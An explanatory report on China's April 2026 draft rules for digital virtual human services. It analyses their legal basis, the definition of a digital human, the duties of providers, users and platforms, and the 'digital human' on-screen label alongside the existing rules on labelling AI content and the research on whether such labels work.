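# China's 2026 draft rules on digital virtual humans

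## What the draft is and how it came about

On 3 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, published the Measures for the Management of Digital Virtual Human Information Services (Draft for Comment). The draft covers digital humans, which are virtual figures that look like people and are controlled by a human performer or a computer program. Such figures already sell goods in livestreams, answer bank customers and read the news. Under the draft, anyone who presents one to the public in China would have to keep a "digital human" label on screen, and anyone who builds one from a real person's face or voice would first need that person's consent. The draft would also ban offering virtual partners or relatives to users under 18. *China moves to regulate digital humans, bans addictive services for children* (2026), a Reuters story in Tuoi Tre News,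 led with the label and the protection of children. No final version had come to light by early December 2026, so the draft is still not binding.

### The regulator and the rank of its rules

The CAC polices online content and coordinates the government's cybersecurity work, but other authorities also regulate the internet. In a July 2026 draft revision of China's general rules for internet services, the CAC (2026) said that it enforces content rules nationwide, while the telecommunications authority controls market entry and the police deal with crime. The CAC also works under a second name, as the office of the Communist Party's central commission for cybersecurity. Both names appear in *新法规目录* (2026), the law firm Han Kun's list of new rules from April 2026. The CAC published the digital human draft on 3 April, and the Party office issued a notice on tipping in livestreams a day later.

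The CAC would lead the regulation of digital humans. CGTN (2026), the international channel of China's state broadcaster, reported that departments for telecommunications, policing, health, market regulation, media, film and copyright would support it, and that local internet offices would apply the same standards in their regions.

The digital human measures would be departmental rules, which ministries and bodies such as the CAC issue. In Chinese law, statutes passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee rank above the administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. Departmental rules rank below both and may not contradict higher-ranking law. A text's rank depends on who issued it, so the word "measures" (办法) in a title does not determine it. For example, the Measures for Internet Information Services, which CAC rules often cite as a legal basis,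 are a State Council regulation.

China has no statute devoted to AI. The lawyers 贾 and 龙 (Jia and Long, 2026) pointed out in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* that regulators therefore have to rely on laws on related subjects. According to CGTN, the digital human draft is based on the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, together with State Council regulations on internet services, network data and the protection of minors online. The CAC has worked this way for years. In *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, 解, 任 and 周 (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026) trace a series of rules for particular uses of AI back to the March 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms. The Deep Synthesis Provisions, which followed in January 2023 and deal with synthetic media, already cover the generation of virtual characters, but no earlier rule was devoted entirely to digital humans.

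The draft's legal rank also limits the fines it can set. Since 2021 the State Council has let departments create fines of up to 100,000 yuan on their own authority, or up to 200,000 yuan in some cases, such as violations that endanger life or health and do actual harm. Article 24 of the draft caps fines at those two amounts, according to CTILS's *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026). The higher cap is about $29,000, a small sum for a large platform.

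### From draft to final text

A draft for comment is the complete text of proposed rules, which a regulator posts with an address and a deadline so that anyone can comment. When the CAC (2025) invited comments on its draft rules for human-like AI services on 27 December 2025, it gave an email address, a postal address in Beijing and 29 days to respond. The digital human draft allowed 33 days.

The CAC then revises the text privately. Its leadership approves the result at a meeting, other ministries agree to it, and the heads of the CAC and those ministries sign a joint order that sets a starting date. The order that opens the Deep Synthesis Provisions, the CAC's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), records these steps. The CAC approved the text on 3 November 2022, the ministries responsible for industry and policing agreed, all three heads signed on 25 November, and the rules took effect on 10 January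 2023. The CAC approved the rules on generative AI, its *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), on 23 May 2023, and an order signed by seven bodies followed on 10 July. The CAC can therefore approve a text weeks before the public learns of it.

The CAC may revise a draft and seek comments again before issuing an order. In July 2026 it did this with its revision of the general internet rules, which it had rewritten to reflect an amended statute and the first round of responses. The wording can also change significantly. The December 2025 draft on human-like AI covered any service in which an AI imitates a human personality and interacts emotionally with people. Jia and Long remarked within days that "emotional interaction" might need a clearer definition. The final text covers only *sustained* emotional interaction, and it exempts customer service bots, work assistants and teaching tools that don't offer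 it. The digital human draft could change as much before it becomes law.

The CAC alone issued the call for comments on digital humans, as it did with the December draft, but four other departments also signed the final version of that earlier draft. If the digital human measures follow the same course, some of the supporting departments that CGTN listed will probably sign the final version too.

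### What the draft contains and what it is for

The draft has 27 articles in five chapters, according to *网信办拟出台新规 全流程规范数字虚拟人服务* on the news site 环球网. The first chapter contains general provisions. The second covers the protection of rights, with provisions on personality rights, personal data, intellectual property and minors. The third sets the service rules, including those on labels, content and data handling. The fourth covers supervision and legal liability. The fifth contains the supplementary provisions, including the definition of "digital virtual human".

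The CAC said the draft aims to promote the healthy and standardised development of digital human services and to protect public interests and order online (Li, 2026, *Draft rules to regulate digital human services*, China Daily). The draft would also encourage technical research, cooperation between companies and universities, and model projects in government and public services, according to an August 2026 column by Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University (陈, 2026, *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用*). The CAC's AI rules routinely encourage research and approved uses, so this provision is not especially significant. The rules on human-like AI contain a similar passage covering algorithms, chips and companionship for the elderly, as the reporter Guo Qian noted (郭, 2026, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*).

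More specifically, the draft responds to the misuse of real people's identities. In the CTILS analysis, the lawyer Xiangxiang Ma writes that people upload unauthorised face swaps and cloned voices faster than the usual enforcement can deal with them. Yu Xun, a professor at East China University of Political Science and Law, said in the report on the Huanqiu site that the law also has to spell out the duties of more kinds of people, because any ordinary user can now make and publish a digital human. Responsibility for complex technology used to fall on a few large platforms and providers.

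The draft was also part of a burst of rule-making. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), by Duan, Wang and two other lawyers at Han Kun, groups it with three other documents from the same weeks: rules on the ethical review of AI research, national standards for humanoid robots, and the final rules on human-like AI. In the lawyers' reading, these form layers. The rules on human-like AI cover its effects on users' emotions, the draft covers its appearance, the robot standards cover its body, and ethical review underlies all three. The rule-making may have been less orderly than this scheme suggests, but the scheme does explain why the CAC wanted separate rules for figures with a human appearance.

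### How a digital human is made

Making a digital virtual human takes two stages. Developers first model the figure, giving it a face, a voice, and usually a body. Then something has to drive it, that is, make it move and speak.

For a three-dimensional figure, artists or scanners build a mesh, a surface of many small polygons, and attach it to a skeleton that software can move. A two-dimensional figure is cheaper and needs no mesh. Instead, a neural network trained on video of a person learns to produce new pictures of the same face. *虚拟数字人系列之六* (段, 徐 and 王 [Duan, Xu and Wang], 2022) names two network designs used for this. An autoencoder learns to compress each picture of a face into a short string of numbers and rebuild the picture from them. Changing the numbers then changes the expression. A generative adversarial network trains two networks together. One generates faces and the other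 classifies pictures as generated or real, which improves the generated faces over time. Many later systems instead use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture is left. For voice cloning, a model learns the sound of a speaker from recordings and can then read out sentences that the speaker never said.

Either a performer or a computer drives the figure. In motion capture, cameras or sensors record a performer's expressions, gestures and speech, and software transfers them to the figure, often live. No person controls a computer-driven figure while it speaks. Software turns a viewer's question into text, a language model writes a reply, a speech synthesiser reads it in the figure's voice, and another model works out the mouth shape for each sound. Simpler versions leave out the language model and recite a script.

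The lawyer Huang Chunlin, writing for retailers in *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*, advises buyers to test how well a virtual human's lips match the sound, how fast it responds and whether it stops talking when a customer interrupts. He also ranks the types of virtual human by legal risk, putting first an interactive, three-dimensional figure that copies a real person and is controlled by a human performer. It is debatable whether a performer makes the figure riskier than a language model would, since a performer can at least notice a false claim about a product and not make it, whereas a model may produce one that nobody planned.

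Digital virtual humans have become much cheaper to make. Chen describes a shift from heavy investment to lightweight generation, which he attributes to large AI models and mature motion capture. This shift explains Yu's remark about ordinary users.

### Three legal notions

Three terms from existing Chinese law do much of the work in the draft.

Personality rights under the Civil Code cover a person's name, image, reputation, honour and privacy. The code protects the voice by analogy to the image. These rights protect a recognisable person however the likeness was made. An animator's drawing of a famous actor can infringe the actor's right in their image even if the animator drew it from memory and scanned nobody's face.

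The Personal Information Protection Law defines sensitive personal information as data whose misuse could easily harm someone's dignity, safety or property. This includes biometric data (such as face and voice prints), medical records, financial accounts and all personal data of children under 14. Modelling a lifelike copy of a person will normally use such data, because the measurements that make the copy convincing also identify the person.

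Article 7 of the draft, as Huang cites it, would require separate consent, after a full explanation, from anyone whose sensitive personal information is used to model a figure, generate its image or build its scenes. Separate consent is consent that a company requests specifically for one kind of processing, so agreeing to general terms does not count. If a singer has signed a contract to advertise a shampoo, for example, in Huang's view the brand cannot assume that the contract also lets it train and run a digital copy of her. It would need her permission to use her image and voice, and her separate consent to the processing of her data.

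Press summaries tend to be imprecise about consent. CGTN wrote that anyone who uses "personal information" to model a digital human must obtain consent, but it left out the word "sensitive", and the requirement of separate consent applies only to sensitive personal information. Little of this is new law. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the draft's rules on likeness overlap with China's existing laws on personal information and personality rights. A person whose face is used for a digital human without authorisation can already complain under both.

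### Where the draft stands

The CAC closed the consultation on 6 May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services*. In an analysis a few days later, Ma asked for lighter duties for small platforms and a gradual introduction. On 5 August Chen urged the authorities to bring the measures into effect soon, with more detail on duties and penalties, which implies they had not yet done so. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services*, an entry in an online tracker of technology rules, lists the measures as "processing consultation" from 6 May. No order adopting them had surfaced by early December, eight months after the draft was published.

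The timing of earlier CAC rules helps put that silence in context. The regulator published its draft of the Deep Synthesis Provisions in January 2022 (translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)*, 2022) and the final text ten months later. The Labelling Measures, which govern marks on AI-generated content, took about six months to go from draft to final text, based on the dates in Technology's Legal Edge's *China released new measures for labelling AI generated and synthetic content* (2025).

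| Rules | Draft | Final text | In force | From draft to final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Synthesis Provisions | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | about 10 months |
| Labelling Measures | September 2024 | 14 March 2025 | 1 September 2025 | about 6 months |
| Rules on human-like AI | 27 December 2025 | 10 April 2026 | 15 July 2026 | about 3½ months |
| Digital human measures | 3 April 2026 | none known | – | 8 months so far |

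Eight months is slow by 2026 standards but within the CAC's normal range, so the wait alone doesn't indicate that the CAC has dropped the draft. If the CAC adopts the measures, companies can expect some time to prepare, because the three finished sets of rules in the table took effect between six weeks and almost six months after publication.

News reports also confuse the digital human draft with the Interim Measures for the Management of Human-like Interactive AI Services (Human-like Interaction Measures for short), which came out one week later and share some of its concerns, such as virtual partners for minors. Think Intelligence's *China Draws the Line on AI Companions With Sweeping 'Digital Human' Regulations*, a newsletter article, gives the draft of 3 April the title of the other document. According to Duan and colleagues, the Human-like Interaction Measures are about how far an AI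 may behave like a person towards its user, while the digital human draft is about whose identity it appears under. A text-only companion chatbot would come under the Human-like Interaction Measures alone. A digital presenter controlled by a human performer through motion capture would come under the draft, even though no AI is conversing with anyone.

The two texts differ even more in legal status, because the Human-like Interaction Measures are in force and the digital human rules are still a draft. A Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (シティユーワ法律事務所), *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), identifies the Measures as Order No. 21 of the CAC and four other departments. The draft has no order number. An article that says China's "digital human law" takes effect on 15 July 2026 is about the Measures.

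## What counts as a digital human, and who answers for it

The draft would apply to a service that uses a digital human, as the draft defines the term, and reaches the public in China over the internet. Most of the hard cases are about whether something counts as a digital human.

### The definition, element by element

In the Chinese wording that Huang reproduces, a digital virtual human is a virtual digital figure that

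- exists in a non-physical world,
- uses computer graphics, digital image processing, AI or similar technology,
- has either a real person or a computation driving it,
- simulates human appearance, and
- has features such as a voice, behaviour, an ability to interact or a personality.

A figure must meet all five criteria. It must exist only on a screen, in a headset or in a projection, which rules out anything with a physical body.

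The draft covers digital humans made without AI, because the word "or" joins the three technologies. A studio could model a figure by hand and have an actress move it in a motion-capture suit, without using AI, and the draft would still cover the result. The Labelling Measures would not, since they deal only with AI-made content. English summaries tend to blur this. Tang (2026), in *Digital Human Information Services Regulated*, joins the technologies with "and", as if a digital human needed all of them. CGTN begins with "AI personalities", although it later gives the scope correctly as AI, digital modelling or graphics.

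Ma reads the draft's wording on driving as including motion capture, and another provision supports this reading. According to Han Kun's overview, the draft would forbid infringing the rights of people who drive digital humans, such as their rights over their personal information and their freedom to choose their work. That ban would have no purpose if the draft covered only figures that software controls.

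A digital human need not resemble a particular person. An older Han Kun article, the first in its series on virtual humans, includes both "Meet GU", a copy of the skier Eileen Gu, and Luo Tianyi, a virtual singer with no real counterpart. It is less clear how human the figure has to look. The definition sets no threshold of realism. Requiring realism would exclude cartoons, but Huang's categories include digital humans with a cartoon image, and Han Kun counts virtual idols, many of which are drawn in cartoon style. In Guangming Daily's *数字虚拟人治理有了可行性前瞻性方案* (2026), Sun Mingxi, vice-president of the Beijing Internet Court, described the draft's core as managing the risks of "high realism". That remark better explains why the CAC wants the rules than which figures they cover.

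The features in the last element are also alternatives, so a voice alone satisfies it. The older Han Kun article defined virtual humans as interactive figures, whereas the draft would also cover a figure that recites a script and cannot respond. Li wrote that digital humans simulate human "appearance and behavior", but of the two, the Chinese text requires only appearance.

### Hard cases

The draft would cover a streamer who appears as a cartoon girl while a camera transfers her expressions to the drawing, because a real person drives the figure, graphics software displays it, and it looks human and has a voice. She would have to keep the "digital human" label on screen even though her regular viewers know that a woman is talking to them live. If she switched to a cartoon cat, it would be less clear whether the draft covered her. A girl with cat's ears still looks human and a realistic cat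 does not, but many avatars fall somewhere in between, and the definition doesn't make clear which of those count.

The definition also does not specify how much a filter can alter a person's image before the result counts as a digital human. A beauty filter applies image processing to a streamer who moves and speaks, and the result looks human. The best argument for excluding such filters is that the picture still shows the streamer and not a virtual figure. That holds when a filter only smooths her skin, but not when it replaces her whole face.

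A voice-only assistant, such as a smart speaker, clearly does not simulate human appearance, even if it has a name and a personality. The Human-like Interaction Measures may still apply to it, because they cover audio services that offer sustained emotional interaction, according to *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (Hong Kong China News Agency, 2026).

A text chatbot with a portrait beside its replies is a harder case. It seems better to read the draft as excluding it, because nothing drives a still picture. Someone who treats the portrait and the chatbot as a single figure could find every element present, since the portrait looks human and the chatbot interacts. On that reading, though, any help page with a stock photograph of an agent might qualify. The narrower reading would still have an odd result. A company whose portrait blinks and moves its lips would come under the draft, and it could escape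 by freezing the face, even if the chatbot's answers stayed the same.

It is unclear whether the draft covers film characters made with computer graphics. Han Kun's older article includes them among virtual humans, and a realistic one would meet the draft's definition. The draft would not apply in a cinema, because the cinema is not providing an internet service. On a streaming site, the answer depends on what providing a service "through" a digital human means. Films would be exempt if the phrase covers only digital humans that deliver the service, as a virtual newsreader does, and not those that are part of the content. Yet Han Kun's overview lists "AI actors" among the draft's typical uses, and actors are also part of the content. The overview notes that the generative AI rules exclude film-making, but does not mention a similar exclusion in the draft.

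Online games raise the same difficulty, since many are full of computer-driven characters with human faces and voices. Huang writes that under Article 3, digital human services in specially regulated fields, including broadcasting and games, would also have to follow the rules of those fields. This suggests that the draft would still apply where those rules do. Taken literally, the draft could require a label over every scene with a computer-generated human character. The CAC is unlikely to want that, and an express exemption for fiction would solve the problem.

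A humanoid robot falls outside the definition because it has a physical body. Han Kun's older article also distinguishes virtual humans from robots and androids, because a virtual human needs a display device. Some robots have a screen for a head that shows an animated human face. The face alone could meet the definition, but the rules would apply only if the robot's owner were also providing an internet information service, and using a robot to guide visitors around a lobby may not count as one.

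The last case is a shop that films an employee for an hour and uses a model to turn the footage into a figure that explains refunds in pre-recorded clips. The draft would cover the figure when the shop puts it on its app, even though the clips are fixed in advance, because a digital human does not have to interact. The customer service exemption in the Human-like Interaction Measures would not help the shop, because it applies only to those rules. An ordinary video of the employee giving the same explanation would not count, because it contains no virtual figure.

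### Serving the public in China

The territorial condition depends on the audience. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China opened consultation on draft Administrative Measures* (2026), the draft covers organisations and individuals who use digital humans to provide internet information services to the public within China. If the shop showed the refund clips only to its own trainees, it would not be serving the public.

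The draft rules seem to apply regardless of where the provider is based. Jia and Long point out that nearly identical wording in the December 2025 draft on human-like AI does not distinguish between Chinese and foreign providers, and they think it can cover services offered from abroad to people in China. By the same reasoning, a Korean entertainment company whose virtual singer performs on a Chinese video site would have to comply with the digital human rules.

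Article 2 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, by contrast, covers anyone who uses the technology within China to provide internet information services, and it does not mention the public in China. A Hangzhou company that makes virtual salespeople only for shoppers in Indonesia would therefore arguably come under those provisions but not the draft.

The published wording does not make clear whether the rules cover a foreign website only if it is aimed at China, or whether it is enough that people there can open it. In practice, the CAC would find it much easier to act when the foreign company uses a Chinese platform, because the platform would have its own duties.

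### Four roles in one livestream

The draft defines three roles, according to Ma. A technical supporter supplies technology for digital human services, a service provider offers those services, and a service user uses them to make, copy or publish information. Both organisations and individuals can hold these roles. Huang adds platforms that spread the content to the public, such as Douyin, JD.com and Tmall.

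Suppose a cosmetics brand wants to sell face cream by livestream at all hours. It hires a marketing agency, which rents a ready-made avatar from a software firm, writes a script and starts a stream on Tmall. The software firm gets its speech synthesis from another company.

On Huang's reading, the speech company is a technical supporter, the software firm is the service provider and Tmall is the platform. The agency and the brand are both service users. Huang usually puts brands in this category, along with distributors, marketing companies and the agencies that manage online influencers. He lists the stream's viewers separately from service users, as he does the real person whose face the software firm copied.

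Small changes in the arrangement can alter these roles. If Tmall itself rented out the avatar, it would be a provider as well as a platform, since Ma counts platforms that offer creation tools as providers. The brand might also become a provider if it moved the avatar to its own app. Ma counts businesses that deploy virtual customer service staff as providers, and Huang accepts that a retailer may sometimes be one.

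The uncertainty arises because the draft defines a provider circularly, as someone who provides digital human services. Such a service could mean supplying people with digital humans, as the software firm does. It could also mean using a digital human to serve the public, which is how the draft describes its own scope. On that reading, the brand is a provider from its first livestream. The CAC could remove much of the doubt by defining the service before the roles.

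Du Cuilan, deputy director of China's national computer emergency response centre, told Guangming Daily that the draft is the first text to distinguish these four parties. That is true for digital humans, but the roles already appear in earlier rules. The Deep Synthesis Provisions refer to providers, technical supporters and users, and the Labelling Measures give duties to platforms. The draft differs from these rules in how much it would require of users.

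The table shows which roles Huang names under four of the draft's main duties. A dash means he does not name the role under that duty.

| Duty | Technical supporter | Service provider | Service user | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the label on screen (Article 13) | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Use lawful data and keep it secure (Article 14) | – | yes | yes | – |
| Monitor risks, manage content and keep logs (Article 15) | – | yes | yes | – |
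| File algorithms that could influence public opinion (Article 21) | yes | yes | – | – |

Suppose the avatar tells viewers that the face cream cures eczema. Huang notes that the Advertising Law applies to digital human livestreams, so the brand could already be liable for a false claim. The draft would also require the brand, the agency and the software firm to each have a system for spotting and responding to such risks. In a commentary on Mondaq, a lawyer warns advertisers that everyone in the commercial chain may have duties under the draft, not only AI developers.

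### Should users have the same duties as providers?

The argument for strict duties on users is that they make the content. Yu argues that the draft makes users share responsibility for the technology rather than just consume it. In his view, its requirements for users on data, publication and labels put into practice the principle that people answer for their own acts. Du goes further and says that users must bear the same responsibility as providers for disclosing the digital human, reviewing content and responding to emergencies.

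Li Qiangzhi, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, told Guangming Daily that having so many parties involved can easily leave nobody responsible. If the face cream stream causes trouble, the brand can blame the agency, the agency can blame the software, and the software firm can say it did not write the script. Chen thinks the draft addresses this evasion. He sums up its approach to users and providers as "whoever actually controls it is finally responsible", with platforms acting as gatekeepers.

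Ma objects that the duties remain "broadly similar" across the three defined roles, which could make the rules harder to enforce and follow. Ma would give lighter duties to technical supporters who supply basic infrastructure and never deal with the public. Large commercial providers could also face stricter duties than individuals who use the technology for personal creative projects.

The objection is only partly right about technical supporters. Huang says they must file algorithms, but he does not mention them under the duties to label, protect data or monitor risks, so their position already differs considerably from a provider's. The objection is much stronger for users. Huang connects three articles with users, but he names providers under them too and does not distinguish between what the two must do. A service user can be an individual, so a student who posts one funny clip with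 a rented avatar would, on the face of it, need arrangements for risk warnings and emergency response.

Article 15 softens this by calling for technical capacity and staff in proportion to the scale of the business. A noodle shop would not need a department of content reviewers, but it would still need some version of the whole system. It is hard to know what a proportionate version would be for a student with no business.

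Chen's principle is also hard to reconcile with equal duties. If responsibility follows control, users and providers should have different duties, because they control different things. The agency chooses the product claims and can stop the stream. The software firm decides whether a customer can switch off the label and, unlike the agency, can repair a model that generates false claims of medical benefits. Some overlap is useful, especially for the label, since one party may catch what the other misses. But requiring someone to monitor a system does little good if they cannot see how it works. Chen also wants the rules to differentiate more, but by risk rather than by role. He favours licences and full audits for uses such as medical diagnosis and financial trading, and mostly later checks for entertainment and basic customer service.

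Contracts could fill part of the gap. According to Ma, providers would have to sign agreements with their users and technical supporters setting out each side's duties on content security and data. Huang advises retailers to specify who adds the label, who handles complaints, who takes the figure down in an emergency and who pays if the supplier fails. A large brand can negotiate these terms, but a small shop will probably have to accept the software firm's standard contract, which may well place as much responsibility as possible on the shop. A private contract would not normally stop the CAC from penalising either party.

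It would make more sense to require every user to keep the label on and avoid deceptive content, but to require risk monitoring only from providers and from businesses that regularly run digital humans. This would keep the most convincing part of Yu's argument, that the person who publishes a digital human should answer for what it tells people, without giving the student the same duties as a software company.

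## The "digital human" label

The draft's best-known duty, in Article 13, would require a prominent sign with the words "digital human" (数字人) in the part of the screen where the figure appears, throughout the service. According to Huang, this duty would apply to providers, service users and platforms. If the sign went missing from the face cream livestream, the software firm, the agency, the brand and Tmall could each be in breach.

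The label would have to stay visible in the display area throughout, so a note in the product description or a caption that fades after the greeting would not be enough. In *New Draft Rules for Digital Avatars and Virtual Humans in China*, written for advertisers, GALA also expects the disclosure to last as long as the figure is in use.

The article requires the sign to be "prominent" but sets no size or contrast. If the picture cuts from the avatar to a product while the avatar keeps talking, there is arguably no display area left to label, so a clip made up mostly of product shots might show the sign for only a few seconds. When a human host and a digital one share the screen, a sign in the corner would satisfy a loose reading of the article but would not tell viewers which host is digital.

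Article 13 also refers to the Labelling Measures, the national rules on labelling AI content. Digital Policy Alert lists compliance with them as a further duty for providers and users. An AI-generated salesperson would therefore need two kinds of label.

### How China already labels AI content

The Labelling Measures cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes generated or synthesised with AI. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), an English text of the rules, distinguishes explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit labels, which are stored in the file's data.

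Article 4 requires explicit labels from services whose output could confuse the public. A video must have a label on its opening screen or around the player. Further labels in the middle or at the end are optional. If the service lets people download the video, the downloaded file must carry the label too.

Article 5 requires an implicit label in the metadata, the descriptive information stored in a file. The label states that the content is synthetic, identifies the company whose service made it, and gives a reference number. The Measures encourage watermarks in the content itself but do not require them.

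Platforms have to look for these labels under Article 6. What they tell viewers depends on what they find:

- If the metadata identifies the content as synthetic, the platform must say so beside it.
- If the metadata has no such label but the uploader declares the content synthetic, the platform must say that it may be.
- If there is neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of generation, it must say that it suspects the content is synthetic.

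The platform then adds its own name and reference number to the metadata. Uploaders must declare synthetic content, and nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label. Under a large exception in Article 9, a provider may give a user a copy without a visible label if its service agreement makes the user responsible for labelling. The provider must keep the records for at least six months.

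The details are in a technical standard, GB 45438-2025, which took effect on the same day as the Measures. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* explains that the prefix GB marks a mandatory standard, which has nearly the force of law, while GB/T marks a recommended one. The standard itself, the Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), requires a visible text label on a video to combine "AI" or "artificial intelligence" with "generated" or "synthesised". The label must appear at an edge or corner of the opening picture for at least two seconds, in characters at least 5% as tall as the picture's shortest side, or 54 pixels on a phone video 1,080 pixels wide. Audio can carry a spoken notice or a short-long, short-short rhythm, which is Morse code for "AI".

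The standard also specifies the format of the hidden label. A metadata field named "AIGC" holds a value of 1 for synthetic content, 2 for content that may be synthetic and 3 for content suspected of being synthetic, followed by the names and reference numbers of the generating service and the platform. A spare field can hold a digital signature, which would help reveal tampering.

### One livestream under both sets of rules

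Suppose the face cream avatar is fully computer-driven, with a generated face and a synthetic voice. The standard has no separate category for livestreams. If the stream counts as video, showing "AI-generated" for two seconds at the start would meet the minimum, and shoppers who joined later would never see the label. If it counts as an interactive interface because the avatar answers comments, a text notice has to stay on screen throughout.

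Article 13 would require digital humans to carry a constant sign. The phrase "digital human" lacks both elements that the standard requires, and "AI-generated" lacks the words that the draft requires. The agency could satisfy both the standard and the draft with a single permanent caption such as "AI-generated digital human", if it was large enough and in the right place. When the agency cut the stream into clips, the software firm would also have to ensure that the exported files carried the hidden label.

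| | Labelling Measures and standard | Article 13 of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "AI" plus "generated" or "synthesised" | "Digital human" |
| Duration | At least 2 seconds for video, constant for interactive interfaces | From start to finish |
| Position | Edge or corner of a video, or a suitable place in an interface | Where the figure appears |
| Minimum size | 5% of a video's shortest side | "Prominent" |
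| Hidden label | Yes, in the file's metadata | None of its own |
| Figure made and driven without AI | Not covered | Covered |

If the agency replaced the language model with an actress in a motion-capture suit, speaking in her own voice, and the figure involved no AI, only the draft would require a label. But many motion-capture systems use AI to track the face, and the standard lists face and posture manipulation among the services that typically need labels, so some human-driven figures would come under both texts.

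Covering the actress makes sense because her viewers can be just as wrong about whose face they are seeing as viewers of a generated avatar, and a swindler using someone else's face can improvise better than most software. But the "digital human" label does not show who is talking. Many viewers will take it to mean a machine and wrongly conclude that nobody hears their comments. Adding a phrase such as "performed live by a person" would easily fix this. The Human-like Interaction Measures more directly address the question of who is talking by requiring companion services to tell users that they are interacting with an AI and not a natural person.

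### Does a label protect viewers?

Huang gives the basic argument for the sign, which is that retailers design digital humans to look real and trustworthy because this sells more goods, and that the same realism leads shoppers to mistake them for people. The argument holds only if people do make this mistake, the mistake harms them, and a constant sign prevents it.

**People mistake digital humans for real ones.** Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) says a few photographs or a short recording are now enough to make a convincing replica. Experiments largely support this. Gray, Davis, Bunce and colleagues tested 664 people on still pictures in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (2025). Typical participants identified only 31% of the generated faces as fake, and people with exceptional face recognition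 identified 41%. A few minutes of training in common rendering errors raised the typical score to 51%. Listeners in Barrington, Cooper and Farid's *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025) recognised a synthetic voice as synthetic about 60% of the time, and took a clone and its original for the same person about 80% of the time.

Video gives viewers only slightly more clues than still images. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi, Schröter and colleagues, 2024) pooled earlier experiments and found an average accuracy of about 57% for video, which was not reliably better than guessing. Shoppers may do worse, because participants in such tests know that some of the material is fake, whereas shoppers usually aren't looking for fakes. But a shopper who watches an avatar for an hour may notice that it repeats its gestures. None of this applies to obvious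 cartoons, such as a cat-girl avatar, because viewers don't mistake them for real people.

Mistaking synthetic people for real ones has caused harm. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* describes videos in which a cloned voice of Lei Jun, the founder of the electronics company Xiaomi, complained about traffic and holidays and used vulgar insults. The videos drew more than 120 million views. In September 2026 the CAC listed accounts that had misled older people with false sales pitches using AI digital humans.

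It is less clear how much of the harm comes from viewers mistaking the figure for a person. If an avatar falsely claims that a cream cures eczema, labeling the avatar does not make the claim true. The mistake matters more when the pitch depends on the speaker being human. An avatar that says "I used this for a month and my skin cleared up" has never used the product, and one in a white coat has no medical degree. In these cases, knowing that the speaker is artificial gives the viewer a reason to reject the claim.

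There is also evidence that customers care whether a person or a machine is selling to them. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong, Fang and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive a loan offer by phone from either a human worker or a voice chatbot. The chatbot sold as well as proficient workers when customers did not know it was a bot. Telling them at the start of the call cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Defenders of labels can reasonably say that companies should not hide a fact that changes so many decisions. But customers also judged the disclosed bot to be less knowledgeable, though it was just as competent, so some may have turned down a loan that suited them.

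A constant "digital human" label prevents viewers from mistaking a digital human for a real person, because people tend to believe labels. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written the arguments and others that a human expert had. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it. The arguments still shifted views by 9.7 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that effect.

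Video may be even harder to discount. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. They showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral offence, and warned some of them beforehand that it was fake. Most participants still relied on the video when judging the person's guilt, including many who believed the warning. The researchers could not rule out that their framing of the task contributed to this.

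Labels therefore seem to help people recognize what they are looking at, but do much less to counteract the effect of what they hear. The sales calls look like an exception, perhaps because a sales pitch often depends on trust in the seller, while a policy argument can persuade regardless of who makes it. If so, the "digital human" label would help most with testimonials and professional advice, and least with plain false statements.

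None of these experiments compared a permanent label with a brief one on a digital human. The case for a permanent label is instead that livestream viewers come and go, and would miss a brief label shown before they arrived. In a 20-second clip, a permanent label probably has little advantage over one shown at the start.

### Objections to the sign

The most common worry is that people stop noticing labels that are everywhere. China's short-video apps already have several to display. Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) links to a report on six categories of content label, including "AI-generated". Labels can also change how people see unlabeled content. In the first experiment in *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear, Collins and colleagues, 2020), with 5,271 participants, warnings on some false headlines made the false headlines without warnings seem more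 accurate. If viewers learn to expect a label on every digital human, an illegal avatar without one may look more human than before.

The CAC can reply that a permanent sign is useful even if most viewers ignore it, since anyone who becomes suspicious can check it, much as shoppers can check a nutrition label. But this argument gets weaker the more often the sign appears on figures that are plainly digital. Exempting obvious cartoons would protect the sign's value on realistic figures, though it would lead to some disputes about what counts as obvious.

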